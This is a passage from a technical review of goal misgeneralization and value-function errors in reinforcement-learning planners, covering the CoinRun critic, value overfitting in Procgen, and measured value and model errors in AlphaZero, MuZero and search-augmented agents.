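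Maps of how strongly each pixel affected the critic's output are weaker evidence than the comparison of images, because the comparison varied the coin directly. The maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin, but Langosco and colleagues caution that the coin might still matter somewhat.

In their next experiment, they made the end wall passable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an agent pursuing what the critic rated highest would stay there, or come back after going through. Instead, in all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it kept moving right and went through.

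Langosco and colleagues say that the policy learned a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy", meaning a proxy that stops matching its goal when the surroundings change. The intended goal was the coin, but the critic learned to favour the wall, which was always beside the coin in training. The policy, trained partly on the critic's estimates, learned to move right, which always led to the wall in training. Moving the coin breaks the link between the coin and the wall, and making the wall passable breaks the link between the wall and moving right.

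They conclude that the policy and the critic have different inductive biases, meaning that each tends toward different solutions among those that fit the training data. The difference arose even though both parts used the same image-processing network and had separate layers only on top of it. (Policy and value estimates also disagree in AlphaZero, where the search uses both.)

### What a planner might do with this critic

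The study did not include a planner, so the following is an inference from its results. Suppose a planner scored its plans with this critic and used a dynamics model that correctly predicted that the wall was passable. Plans that stopped at the wall would score higher than plans that went through it, so the planner would probably run to the wall and stay there. The policy from the same training run instead goes as far right as it can. One training run can thus produce two different wrong goals, and which one the agent pursues depends on whether the policy or a planner using the critic chooses its actions.

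The planner's other parts could change the outcome. With an accurate reward predictor, it would collect a coin that lay within its planning horizon. At the study's discount factor of 0.999, a plan to collect a coin three steps away would score about 9.97, whereas a coin expected at a wall 50 steps away is worth at most 9.51. But if the planner looked only three steps ahead and the coin were ten steps away on a ledge, the choice would depend on the critic, which does not respond to the coin. The reward predictor might also have learned to associate reward with the wall, because every reward in its training data arrived beside one. If all the candidate plans came from the policy, they might all go through the wall, and the planner could not choose to stop.

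The experiment cannot show how a planner would behave, because its agent did not use the critic to choose actions. Langosco and colleagues tested the critic on scenes from the game, while a planner would search many imagined scenes for the one with the highest estimated value. It might find a tall wall in the middle of a level, or a distorted image that scores even higher. The 2 percent experiment also did not measure whether the extra levels corrected the critic as well as the policy.

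A planner might also do better than the policy did. Langosco and colleagues point out that a policy could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the true values. A planner that used the same accurate critic would avoid that failure as long as its search found good plans.

### Reading the features of a value function

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) had already examined which objects affect a CoinRun critic. The researchers trained a network on the original version of the game, where the coin is also at the end of the level, until it failed only about 1 level in 200. Because the coin is the only reward, the critic's output is effectively the probability of finishing the level, discounted for the time it takes.

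Their method divides this output into contributions from one of the network's inner layers, then groups the contributions into a few features, most of which respond to one kind of object, such as coins, buzzsaws or enemies. To check that the features were real, they edited the network to remove its buzzsaw feature. Failures caused by buzzsaws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 percent of levels, and other failures hardly changed. When they made buzzsaws invisible to the original network, it failed 32.2 percent of levels because of buzzsaws, so the edited network must have had other ways of detecting them.

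Coins usually contributed positively to the estimate, which can be consistent with the finding that the coin made no difference. Coins and long walls appear together at the end of every ordinary level, and Hilton and colleagues explain that the network can divide the credit between them in many ways. In their example, the estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. The table shows two divisions they mention and adds a third that resembles the critic of Langosco and colleagues.

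| Credit for the coin | Credit for the wall | Coin and wall together | Coin alone | Wall alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| +3 | −1 | +2 | +3 | −1 |
| 0 | +2 | +2 | 0 | +2 |

All three fit the training levels equally well. A planner using the second would seek coins and avoid walls, and one using the third would run to the wall. A critic examined on ordinary levels can therefore appear to value the right object. The difference appears only on levels that separate the coin from the wall. The network that Hilton and colleagues studied also ran past the coin when other researchers moved it.

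They also found recognition errors. The estimate once jumped from 95 to 98 percent for a single time step because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. In another case, the network mistook the crouching agent for a buzzsaw, and the estimate fell from 94 to 85 percent. Neither error lasted long enough to affect what the agent did.

A planner might be more sensitive to such errors. With a discount factor of 0.999, a rise from 95 to 98 percent is worth as much as finishing the level about 31 steps sooner. A planner comparing several safe routes could therefore take a detour to a patch of background that looked like a coin. That would be a recognition error, not necessarily a wrong goal, unless the planner reliably sought out such shapes.

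The network may also be unreliable on images unlike those in the game. Hilton and colleagues tried to generate images that would strongly activate particular features, but got only clouds of colour. They suspect that the network identifies objects from small arrangements of pixels, which works on real game images but gives unpredictable results on others. A planner's critic could have the same problem if the dynamics model generates flawed images.

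Learned reward functions can have similar weaknesses. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) applied related methods to them and found that they often rely on incidental aspects of the environment. It also found that existing methods often highlight irrelevant changes in the reward, so interpreting a reward predictor may require different tools from interpreting a policy.

### Why values may overfit more than policies

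Hilton and colleagues also trained agents on only 100 levels. The critic's estimate rose smoothly through each level, which suggests that the network had memorized how many steps were left. Its features responded mainly to irrelevant background objects. The agents finished nearly all of the training levels but only 62 to 64 percent of new ones. Agents trained on 100,000 levels finished more than 99 percent of both.

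Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why a value estimate would depend so heavily on the individual level. They compare two levels of Ninja, another Procgen game. The opening scenes differ only in their colours and background patterns, and the best action in both is to move right, but a trained agent needs 24 steps to finish one level and 50 to finish the other. With a reward of 10 at the end and a discount factor of 0.999, the opening scenes are worth about 9.76 and 9.51. The features that matter for play do not reveal this difference. A critic can still predict it on the training levels by learning that a black background means a higher value than a blue one, while the policy does not need the background to choose its actions.

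A PPO agent trained on 200 levels behaved as this explanation predicts. Its value estimate rose almost linearly over the course of a Ninja level, as if the remaining length were known. The estimate of an agent trained on 10,000 levels did not rise this way. This second agent played better on new levels but predicted value less accurately on its training levels.

Raileanu and Fergus were mainly concerned that the policy can pick up these misleading features if it shares a network with the critic. They gave the policy and critic separate networks and trained the policy's network to predict the *advantage*, which is how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour. The advantage depends less on how much of the level remains. On a scale where ordinary PPO scores 100, their method scored 162 on new levels. The separate critic still showed the straight line, but this no longer harmed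 the policy.

Separating the networks would not protect a planner in the same way, because the planner uses the critic's estimates to choose between plans. An error that is the same throughout a level would not change the planner's choice, but Raileanu and Fergus note that the background can change during a level, and the error could then raise the estimates of some plans more than others.

Newer measurements support the idea that policies and critics need different information. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) measured how much information the features inside an agent's networks contain about which training level it is in. A separate policy network contained 20 percent less of this information than a shared network, and a separate critic network contained 35 percent more. These figures are for PPO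 on Procgen, and other algorithms showed the same pattern.

Garcin and colleagues argue that value is inherently more specific to a level than the best action is, because it depends on everything that may happen later in that level. They give the example of an assembly line where an agent accepts or rejects one part at a time. The policy only has to detect whether the current part is defective, but the critic has to estimate how many parts are still to come, which differs between levels.

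Some of the information about levels is therefore useful to the critic, and a critic that contains more of it is not necessarily making larger errors. Moon, Lee and Song (2022), in *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for errors more directly. They tested whether adjusting a value network to improve its estimate for one state would also help with other states. They measured this by the similarity between the changes that training would make for each pair of states:

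$$\rho(s,s') = \frac{g(s)\cdot g(s')}{\lVert g(s)\rVert\,\lVert g(s')\rVert}$$

Here g(s) is the gradient of the value network's error at state s, which determines how training would adjust the network. A score near 1 means that what the network learns about one state carries over to the other, while a low score suggests that it is memorizing states separately. The average score fell as the number of training levels rose to 200.

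This does not necessarily contradict the finding that agents trained on thousands of levels memorize less. Moon and colleagues used at most 200 levels and kept the total amount of play fixed, so each additional level left less experience of the others. They also measured how learning carries over between states, not whether the network knows a level's length. They did not make the same measurement on policies, so their result does not show that critics memorize more than policies do. Penalizing large value estimates improved average scores across the Procgen games on both training and new levels.

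Memorizing levels is also different from learning a wrong goal. A critic that has memorized the lengths of 200 levels may give poor estimates in a new level without favouring any particular outcome. The CoinRun results are stronger evidence that the critic learned a proxy goal, because its estimates were high at a recognizable place, the end wall.

### Has a planner pursued a known proxy?

A direct demonstration would first show that a predictor favours a proxy, then show that a planner using that predictor to choose its actions competently pursues the proxy in a new setting. No such experiment seems to have been published, although a small or recent one would be easy to miss.

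*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) comes closest to making this comparison. Bakshi and Bose used people's choices between pairs of clips to train a network to score robot movements, and a planner used the scores to compare action sequences. At each step, the planner sampled 256 sequences of 20 actions near those suggested by a policy that imitated recorded behaviour. It then took a weighted average of the sequences, giving more weight to those with higher scores, and carried out the first action. Concentrating the weight on the highest-scoring sequences could make the planner optimise the score more strongly. In the main experiments, the planner used the true simulator, so failures could not come from errors in a dynamics model.

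When the planner for a simulated running robot used learned scores, harder search reduced the true return from 480 to 262. When it used the true reward, harder search raised the return from 884 to 980. The result was even clearer for a simulated arm that had to open a drawer. The scoring network had learned from 300 comparisons by one of the researchers. With the gentlest search, the arm opened the drawer in all 20 runs, but with harder search it never did. The imitating policy opened it in all 10 runs without planning.

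These results show that a planner can do worse than the policy it starts from because it searches too hard for high scores. They do not by themselves show that the planner pursued a coherent wrong goal, since one that exploited a different random error in each run would also leave the drawer shut every time. One of Bakshi and Bose's warnings applies particularly to proxies. Their safest remedy, which sets the strength of the search from a person's rankings of 100 pairs of plans, cannot detect a bias that the person and the scoring network share.

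Other planners have instead gone wrong by pursuing states they could not reach. Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues (2024), in *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning*, studied agents that imagine a target state and then try to reach it. In their test game, an agent has to find a sword and a shield before it faces a monster, and it can never put either down. Once it has the sword, it can no longer reach any state without it, but a planner may still choose such a state as its next target and waste its effort. Zhao and colleagues reduced this behaviour by adding a network that estimates how long each target would take to reach and rejects the impossible ones.

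The main error there is misjudging what the agent can reach, and the target need not have been correlated with reward in training. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* still relates this work to goal misgeneralization, because a planner that accepts a bad target will pursue it. The paper argues that judging targets correctly also reduces capability failures, since the agent has to know what it can do.

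A wrong dynamics model can also make a planner fail when the goal changes. *AnyGoal* (2026) tests learned dynamics models on new goals in familiar environments. A model trained on pushing a T-shaped block did badly when the task was to avoid the block, even though this required only simple two-dimensional movement. The benchmark tests how models predict and represent their surroundings, so failing it does not imply that a reward or value predictor had learned a proxy.

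### Research on how goals generalize in 2026

The largest recent study relevant to predicting which goals a policy will learn is *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, by Brown and Young. They trained agents to find coloured shapes in small mazes, some with one goal and others with two goals in succession. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, using 100 mazes for each pair, and recorded which object it reached first.

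For 108 of the agents, the researchers gave every object a score, so that the difference between two objects' scores determined how likely the agent was to choose one over the other. The scores predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 percent of the pairs that had not been used to calculate them. The agents' preferences were therefore largely consistent, even though they had never had to choose between most of these objects in training. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and a preference from the first stage of training often persisted after the second.

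Brown and Young then extended the data to 298 agents and predicted the preferences from the training history alone. In their model, ten numbers w summarize what an agent has learned to pursue. In the simplest case, training on a new goal changes them to approximately

$$w' = w + \frac{1/\tau - v}{\lVert S^{\top}\phi\rVert^2}\;S^{\top}\phi$$

The vector φ lists the goal's features, such as "red" and "cross", and v is the value the agent already gives the goal. The matrix S describes how readily the agent learns each feature and how much it confuses one with another. Learning stops when v reaches 1/τ, where τ is a constant. If an agent has already learned to pursue red objects, a red cross starts with a fairly high v, so little is left to learn and the cross shape gains less value than it otherwise would. The experiments showed the same effect. The model was fitted only to agents trained in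 one stage, but it also predicted the preferences of agents trained in two.

These agents were all PPO policies with the same kind of image network, not planners. The "values" in the study are preferences inferred from behaviour, not a critic's estimates. Brown and Young suggest extending the work to methods such as DQN, which chooses the action with the highest estimated value. That would bring the work closer to planning, because the learned estimates would directly determine each choice.

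Work on preventing goal misgeneralization has also focused on policies. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* compares training to maximize average reward with training to minimize the largest regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best possible reward in a level. Rare levels where the proxy and the goal differ hardly affect the average, but an agent that follows the proxy has large regret in them. The paper proves that goal misgeneralization can occur when training approximately maximizes average reward, but not when it approximately minimizes the largest expected regret. In its experiments, existing regret-based methods of choosing levels were more robust than random choice, but they did not always find a policy that minimized the largest expected regret.

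Researchers could fairly easily adapt the existing tests to planners. They could keep the CoinRun critic fixed, let a planner use it to choose actions in a game with a passable end wall, and see whether the planner stops at the wall. Repeating the test with several separately trained critics would show whether the planner goes to the same place each time.

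## Measurements of where value networks go wrong in AlphaZero and MuZero

The CoinRun agent did not use its critic to choose actions after training, but AlphaZero and MuZero use their value networks in every search. Some games that such programs learn are solved, meaning that a computer can work out which side wins from any position with perfect play. In these games, researchers can compare a value network's predictions with the correct answers.

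### Every position in Tic-Tac-Toe

Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, trained small AlphaZero networks on Tic-Tac-Toe, a 4x4 version of it, and Connect Four. Tic-Tac-Toe has so few positions that they could check the value network on every legal one. They also tested the trained agents in 1,000 games against a perfect opponent, with the agents moving first in some and second in others. The agents soon played optimally, which in Tic-Tac-Toe means drawing against such an opponent.

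The value predictions were much worse than the play. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, and the error is the squared difference between the prediction and the true value, with a maximum of 4. On a won position, an error above 1 means the network predicted a loss, and an error above 3.5 means it predicted a loss with great confidence. Errors clustered noticeably in both ranges. In one example, the policy chose the winning move while the value network rated the position as lost.

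Errors were largest on positions that the agent had rarely or never visited in training. AlphaZero's search steers its self-play games away from moves that look bad, so the network trains on few of the positions that follow them.

That pattern looks more like arbitrary output on unfamiliar inputs than like a learned proxy. Grupen and colleagues did not connect the wrong predictions to any feature of the board, and they found that the network could rate a position differently from its rotated or mirrored copy. A proxy such as "whoever holds the centre wins" would give every copy the same rating, so comparing copies would not reveal a proxy of that kind.

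The two larger games have too many positions to check one by one, so Grupen and colleagues searched for bad predictions by making the agent play the move it rated least likely across 100,000 games. They found 10,241 endgame positions with errors above 1 in 4x4 Tic-Tac-Toe and 52,768 in Connect Four. More than 10,000 of the 4x4 positions produced large errors in each of three separately trained networks, so the errors were not all accidents of one training run. These counts do not measure how common large errors are in ordinary play, because they come from a search designed to find such errors.

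### When the policy and the value network disagree

To measure the disagreement between the two parts, Grupen and colleagues turned the value network into a policy of its own. It looks one move ahead and gives move a the probability

$$\pi_v(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{v(s'_a)}}{\sum_b e^{v(s'_b)}}$$

where v(s′ₐ) is the predicted value of the position after that move. They then compared this with AlphaZero's usual policy π_p, which depends on how often the search visited each move. Their measure of misalignment is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

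$$D_{KL}(\pi_p\,\|\,\pi_v)=\sum_a \pi_p(a\mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi_p(a\mid s)}{\pi_v(a\mid s)}$$

which is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π_v gives less probability to the moves that π_p prefers.

This measure can be well above zero even when the value network and the search are both right. Suppose one move wins, three lose, the value network rates all four perfectly, and the search always picks the winning move. Values only range from −1 to 1, so π_v gives the winning move a probability of 71 percent, and the divergence is 0.34. This may partly explain why, in a control experiment, a network trained from random starting positions had almost no large value errors but higher misalignment than ordinary AlphaZero. Grupen and colleagues conclude that accuracy and alignment are different properties.

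The proposed remedy, VISA-VIS, changes training in two ways. The agent sometimes picks its move with π_v instead of the search, so the value network also influences which positions the agent learns from. For every position the agent stores, it also stores the rotated, mirrored or colour-swapped copy whose predicted value differs most from the original's.

| Game | Positions tested | Value error, before and after | Misalignment, before and after |
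|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-Tac-Toe | All legal positions; value error on poorly covered ones | 1.44 → 0.64 | About 50% lower |
| 4x4 Tic-Tac-Toe | 10,241 chosen for large errors | 2.63 → 1.20 | 1.41 → 0.33 |
| Connect Four | 52,768 chosen for large errors | 2.36 → 1.29 | 0.98 → 0.43 |

Misalignment fell most in 4x4 Tic-Tac-Toe, by 76 percent. This result is also the most convincing, because it doesn't depend on positions chosen for AlphaZero's failures. The remedy cut the error on poorly covered Tic-Tac-Toe positions by more than half and left 0.6 percent of all positions with an error above 3, about a seventh of the original share. In the larger games, some of the improvement could come from how the positions were selected, since a newly trained ordinary network might also do better on positions where an earlier one failed. After the remedy, the average error on those positions was still above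 1, the original threshold for a large error.

### Values learned from imperfect games

AlphaZero's value network learns from the results of games the program plays against itself. If a player wins from a lost position because the opponent makes a mistake, the network may learn to rate that position as good. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) found that in their Connect Four games, the player to move won from 117 of the 814 positions (14.4 percent) that a perfect solver rated as lost.

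A value network may rate a position highly because the player usually wins from it in self-play, even though the player would not win against perfect play. In that case the network has generalized correctly from its training labels, and the error is in the labels, which come from self-play games. The high rating can still lead a planner to choose bad moves against a stronger opponent.

Kong and colleagues also found that AlphaZero played Connect Four strongly but not perfectly. Their agents chose one of the solver's best moves 78.5 percent of the time in 60 full games, but in only 33 of 56 positions reached by random moves. All 60 games contained at least one mistake. The test is strict because the solver's scores also favour quicker wins. When Kong and colleagues also trained the policy on some of the solver's moves, the agents matched the solver more often, but the share of lost positions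 that were later won did not fall.

### Errors in MuZero's predicted rewards

MuZero's scores can go wrong in more places than AlphaZero's, because MuZero also has to learn the dynamics and the rewards. He and colleagues tested this additional part by taking a state, choosing a sequence of h actions, and comparing the rewards that really follow with the rewards that MuZero's model predicts:

$$\text{value prediction error}=\left|\;\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k}\;-\;\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k u_t^k\;\right|$$

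Here r is the real reward at each step and u is the predicted reward. The error for a whole policy is the absolute value of the average difference over the sequences that the policy might choose. Despite its name, this error does not involve the value network.

The researchers trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, 30 on Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. When the agent followed its own policy, the model predicted the next few rewards almost perfectly. But the error grew with every further step, up to ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout.

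They then tested the model on every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, and of four in the other games, and ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them. The model's errors were larger for less likely sequences. Models from early in training also made large errors when evaluating the same agent's later, better policies in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. This limits planning, because a search cannot identify better actions if the model does not predict that they will earn more. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for the policies' rewards to differ.

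### How the policy prior keeps the search near familiar actions

At each node z of its search tree, MuZero follows the action a with the highest value of

$$Q(z,a)+c\;\pi(a\mid z)\;\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(z,b)}}{1+N(z,a)}$$

Q is the average value the search has found for the action so far, N is the number of visits, and π is the policy prior. The factor c starts at about 1.25 and rises very slowly as visits accumulate.

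Suppose ten actions have the same Q, and the prior gives 0.91 to a familiar action and 0.01 to each of the others. After n visits to the familiar action, its prior divided by one plus its visit count is 0.91/(1 + n), while the same ratio for each unvisited action is still 0.01. The search therefore visits the familiar action about 90 times before it tries any other, so a search of 50 simulations would never try the other nine. With a uniform prior, it would try all ten within its first ten simulations.

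He et al. compared planning with the trained prior and with a uniform one. To test the dynamics and reward model rather than the value network, they replaced the value network's estimates with random continuations inside the model. They ran the same searches with the exact simulator for comparison.

With the uniform prior, planning with the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. It worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though much less well than planning with the simulator. With the trained prior and enough simulations, planning with the learned model beat the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but the improvement was small compared with the improvement from planning with the simulator. In Breakout, planning with the learned model did not improve on the prior.

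Measurements in Cart Pole also suggest that the prior steers the search away from the model's errors. After 2,000 training steps, searches with the trained prior stayed closer to the actions it favoured, and the model predicted the rewards of those simulated paths more accurately. He et al. say that the prior indirectly accounts for the model's uncertainty. It does so only because the agent's past behaviour determined both which actions the prior favours and where the model has data. If the environment changes, the model may no longer predict the results of familiar actions well.

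The prior can also keep the search away from good moves, as shown by two tests of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program of the AlphaZero type. In one position from *Impartial Games* (2022), the prior gave 50.4 percent to a losing pawn move, even though the value network correctly rated another move as 90.3 percent likely to win. *Chess AI* (2021) describes a puzzle with a forced checkmate that Leela did not find after searching 60 million positions. Of those, 92.5 percent followed a single first move, and only 7.4 percent followed the check that begins the mate. The prior was partly responsible, but the solution also includes a sacrifice that looks bad until the search reaches the mate.

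### The value network with exact rules

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated the value network's errors from those of the dynamics model. They gave trained MuZero agents an exact simulator and replaced the usual tree search with a breadth-first search, which tries all the actions at one depth before going deeper and does not use the policy prior. The value network was then the only learned part the search used.

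Performance dropped sharply with any amount of breadth-first search. Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, has five possible actions at each step, so a search of five simulations evaluates the result of each action once and picks the action with the highest value. An agent using this search did much worse than one that followed the policy prior.

Hamrick and colleagues suggest that the value network makes larger errors after actions that the policy rarely takes, so a search that tries every action will often pick one that the network overrates. They point out that any planner that uses the value function without the prior could have this problem in games where rewards are rare. Random errors could produce the same collapse. If the search kept choosing the same kind of bad state, that would be evidence that the network had learned a proxy, but they did not report whether it did.

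According to *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Leela plays better when it tries every legal move and picks the one with the best value than when it uses its policy network alone. So a strong chess program's value network can be accurate enough to choose good moves without a policy prior, even one move away from the program's usual play.

### Averaging out the dynamics model's errors

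*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) examines why MuZero plays so well with an inaccurate dynamics model. The researchers trained MuZero on 9x9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row), Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong, together with an extra network that turned its internal states into pictures. The pictures of imagined positions grew blurrier the further ahead the model predicted, and more so in the Atari games than in the board games. In Breakout, even the picture of the current state was missing the ball.

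They attribute this to the search averaging many predictions. In Go, some values of imagined positions were too high and others too low, so the average over a path was much more accurate than a single value from deep in the search. In Gomoku, the errors levelled off. Averaging made no significant difference in Pong, where the errors were probably all in the same direction, but those errors stayed within a narrow range.

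The "right figure" in this comparison was the same value network's output for the real position. The test therefore measures how much the dynamics model changes the value, and would not detect a mistake that the value network makes about both real and imagined positions. Averaging would not remove such a mistake either, because if the network overrates every position that contains some proxy, the average over a path through such positions is also too high.

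One of their tests did compare value predictions with the true result. As a Gomoku game nears its end, MuZero's search tree fills with impossible positions in which play continues after a player has won. The value network still predicted the real winner accurately for about ten moves past the end. This suggests that impossible states don't necessarily mislead a planner, at least when the network already predicts the result correctly before the search reaches them.

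A different problem can arise if the dynamics model is random, as it must be to represent chance events. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) proved in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* that the part of MuZero's training that uses imagined states can then produce wrong values even if the model is perfect. Suppose a door leads with equal probability to a room worth 10 or an empty room. During training, the agent enters one room while the model independently samples an imagined room, and the training step pulls the imagined room's value toward the real room's. Because the two rooms differ half the time, the value that minimizes the training error is 5 for both, so a planner could no longer tell the room worth 10 from the empty one.

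More data would not fix this. Voelcker and colleagues recommend training the value function on real states and correcting the model's training objective separately. Standard MuZero uses a deterministic model, so this problem does not explain the errors that He and colleagues or Guei and colleagues measured.

### Does search repair the errors or hide them?

Grupen and colleagues argue that search masks the faults they found, since an agent can play optimally even when its value network is wrong and disagrees with its policy. They suspect that these faults contribute to the losses that opponents have forced on strong Go programs. Grupen's dissertation, *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), includes the same study and also describes the policy and value networks as far from optimal on their own.

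The matches don't show how much the search corrected bad predictions. The search may have corrected them, because in Tic-Tac-Toe it soon reaches finished games, whose results override a bad prediction. But a game between two perfect players visits only a few of the legal positions, and the worst errors were on positions the agent had seldom or never seen. The agent may have drawn its games without having to correct those errors. Starting games from the misjudged positions would distinguish between the two explanations.

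Search sometimes clearly corrects the value network's error. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) describes a problem in which Black can save a group of stones by letting White capture some of them and then capturing in return. In one position in this sequence, the network's value for White was 0.99, close to a certain win. The study suggests that such patterns were too rare in the training data. The solver still proved that Black survives, after examining 522,342 positions, because it could keep searching until it had a proof. A game-playing program has to stop and choose a move.

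Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, measured how quickly additional search helps Leela. They generated 200,000 random chess positions without pawns, in which rotating or mirroring the board makes no difference to the game. When Leela searched 400 positions, its evaluations of equivalent boards still differed by more than 0.25, on a scale from −1 to 1, in 0.6 percent of cases. Across their tests, eight times as much search reduced the number of inconsistencies only by a factor of between 3 and 6.6. A program designed to look for inconsistencies found up to nine times as many as random sampling did. A targeted search, by a person or a program, can thus find errors fairly easily even when they are rare in a random sample.

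A recent experiment shows that value errors can affect a program's moves even after a search. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026) trained a value network without tree search. Its target for each position was its current estimate of the best value reachable in one move. In Connect Four and 7x7 Hex, a game about connecting two sides of a board, this network was more accurate than the AlphaZero networks they trained, including those that used 512 simulations per move.

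Boige and colleagues then kept AlphaZero's policy and search but swapped in the more accurate value network. The program threw away fewer won or drawn games against a perfect solver at every number of simulations, so the search had not been correcting all of AlphaZero's value errors. When they used a search without a policy, AlphaZero's values did markedly worse than the new ones. They infer that AlphaZero relies more on its policy to make up for weaker values.

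Boige and colleagues' method was stable in all 20 training runs in each of the two games. This is surprising because its target takes a maximum over estimates, which causes overestimation in Q-learning. They suggest that taking turns helps. A position rated too high for one player is rated too low for the other, so an overestimate becomes an underestimate one move earlier, and the errors may partly cancel. They have not tested this explanation, and it would not apply to planners without an opponent, such as those used in robots.

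How much search helps MuZero depends on the game. In tests by Guei and colleagues, larger searches kept improving play in Go and Gomoku but made no difference in Pong. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance fell once the search reached thousands of simulations, possibly because errors in the imagined states accumulated. Hamrick and colleagues found that searching at test time raised MuZero's scores by only 7.4 percentage points across their tasks. Search contributed more during training. An agent that trained with search but acted on its policy alone reached a median of 90 percent of the full agent's performance.

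Hamrick and colleagues also trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes of Minipacman, a small version of Ms. Pacman, and tested them on new mazes without further training. With the learned model, search helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, after which scores dropped sharply. With the exact simulator, search helped more, especially for agents that had seen few mazes, so it made up for some of what the networks had not learned. But scores levelled off far below those of agents trained directly on the new kind of maze, and began to fall at 3,125 simulations. Hamrick and colleagues attribute that fall to errors in the value network and the prior, since the simulator made none.

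## Experiments that add search to an already trained value function

AlphaZero and MuZero search during training, so their value networks learn from games played with search. Other researchers have added search to agents that normally act without it and compared the scores. In several of these experiments, search lowered the scores, even though it gives an agent more information about the consequences of its actions.

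### Atari agents with an exact simulator

Hallak and colleagues added their exhaustive tree search, which looked one to four steps ahead, to publicly available Rainbow agents without changing the value function. These agents reach superhuman scores on Atari games by choosing the action with the highest estimated value. Since an Atari emulator supplied the exact states and rewards, only the value function could be wrong.

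The score fell in many games, sometimes to the level of random play. It fell most when the search looked only one step ahead.

In one example from Breakout, the ball is dropping and the best action is to move the bat left. From the current frame alone, the value function correctly rates "left" highest. A one-step search instead simulates each of the four actions and applies the value function to the resulting frames. The frame after "left" gets the lowest rating, so the search moves the bat right. Hallak and colleagues point out that this low rating is correct, because the agent is about to lose anyway. The other three ratings are too high, because the trained agent mostly moves left here and the value function was therefore trained on few frames that follow the other actions.

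The one-step search chose the same action as the original agent in 18 percent of states in Breakout and 1.96 percent in Frostbite. Random choices would have agreed more often, 25 percent of the time with Breakout's four actions and 5.6 percent with Frostbite's 18. The search therefore steered the agent away from the actions whose values it had learned best, as one would expect if the least reliable values tend to produce the highest scores. The Bellman error for the other actions was 1.5 times as large as for the agent's own choice in Breakout, and twice as large in Frostbite. Frostbite also had the largest drop in performance of all the games, and its many actions give a search more chances to find an overrated state.

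With Hallak and colleagues' bias correction, even a one-step search improved on the original agent, and scores rose further with each additional step. At four steps, scores had more than doubled in several games and were about five times as high in BeamRider. Part of this gain may come from tuning, since the researchers tried several correction strengths. The correction was not always needed, since search in Asteroids worked just as well without it.

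Agents that searched from the start of training did not seem to have this problem. Hallak and colleagues trained DQN, a simpler relative of Rainbow, with plain search for two days on each of five games. With a four-step search, it beat published DQN scores from the same stage of training in all five, for example by 17,929 to 1,664 in Asteroids. With a one-step search, it scored below them in Ms. Pacman and Space Invaders. An agent that searches during training visits the states that its search overrates, and the rewards it receives there can correct its estimates.

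### Adding search to MR.Q

Searching during training does not always prevent the problem, as Chang and colleagues found with simulated robots. They started with MR.Q, which normally acts through its policy and learns to predict rewards and next states only to improve its encoding of observations. MR.Q already had the parts a planner needs, so they added the search from TD-MPC2, which scores 512 three-action sequences, including 24 from the policy, and refines them over six rounds. MR.Q then used this search to choose its actions throughout training and testing.

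On Gym, a set of five simulated robots, search cut the average score from 1.46 to 0.67, where 1 is the score of an older method called TD3. On the 28 tasks of the DeepMind Control Suite, it cut the score from 0.84 to 0.65 out of a possible 1. On HumanoidBench, which simulates a humanoid robot, search made little difference when the robot had no hands (0.48 without search and 0.46 with it), but raised the score from 0.31 to 0.38 when the robot had hands.

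MR.Q predicted the next three states about as accurately as TD-MPC2 did, yet search hurt MR.Q on all 12 Control Suite tasks in this comparison and helped TD-MPC2 on 11 of them. A poor dynamics model therefore does not explain MR.Q's losses. The average error in the plans' total scores does not explain the difference either. When the task was to make a humanoid stand, that error was about 4 points for MR.Q and about 41 for TD-MPC2, but search lowered MR.Q's task score by 757 points out of a possible 1,000 and raised TD-MPC2's by 234.

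An average error does not show whether the errors favour the wrong plans. *GOALPOST* (2026), a study of planners that update their dynamics models during use, similarly notes that planning depends on how errors differ between candidate plans. Search lowered TD-MPC2's score on four of the five Gym tasks.

Search can also fail when there are no errors at all. Chang and colleagues describe a chain of states in which one of ten actions leads forward and the others lead to a dead end. If a planner samples m random sequences of n actions, it finds one that stays on the chain with probability

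$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{10^{\,n}}\right)^{m}$$

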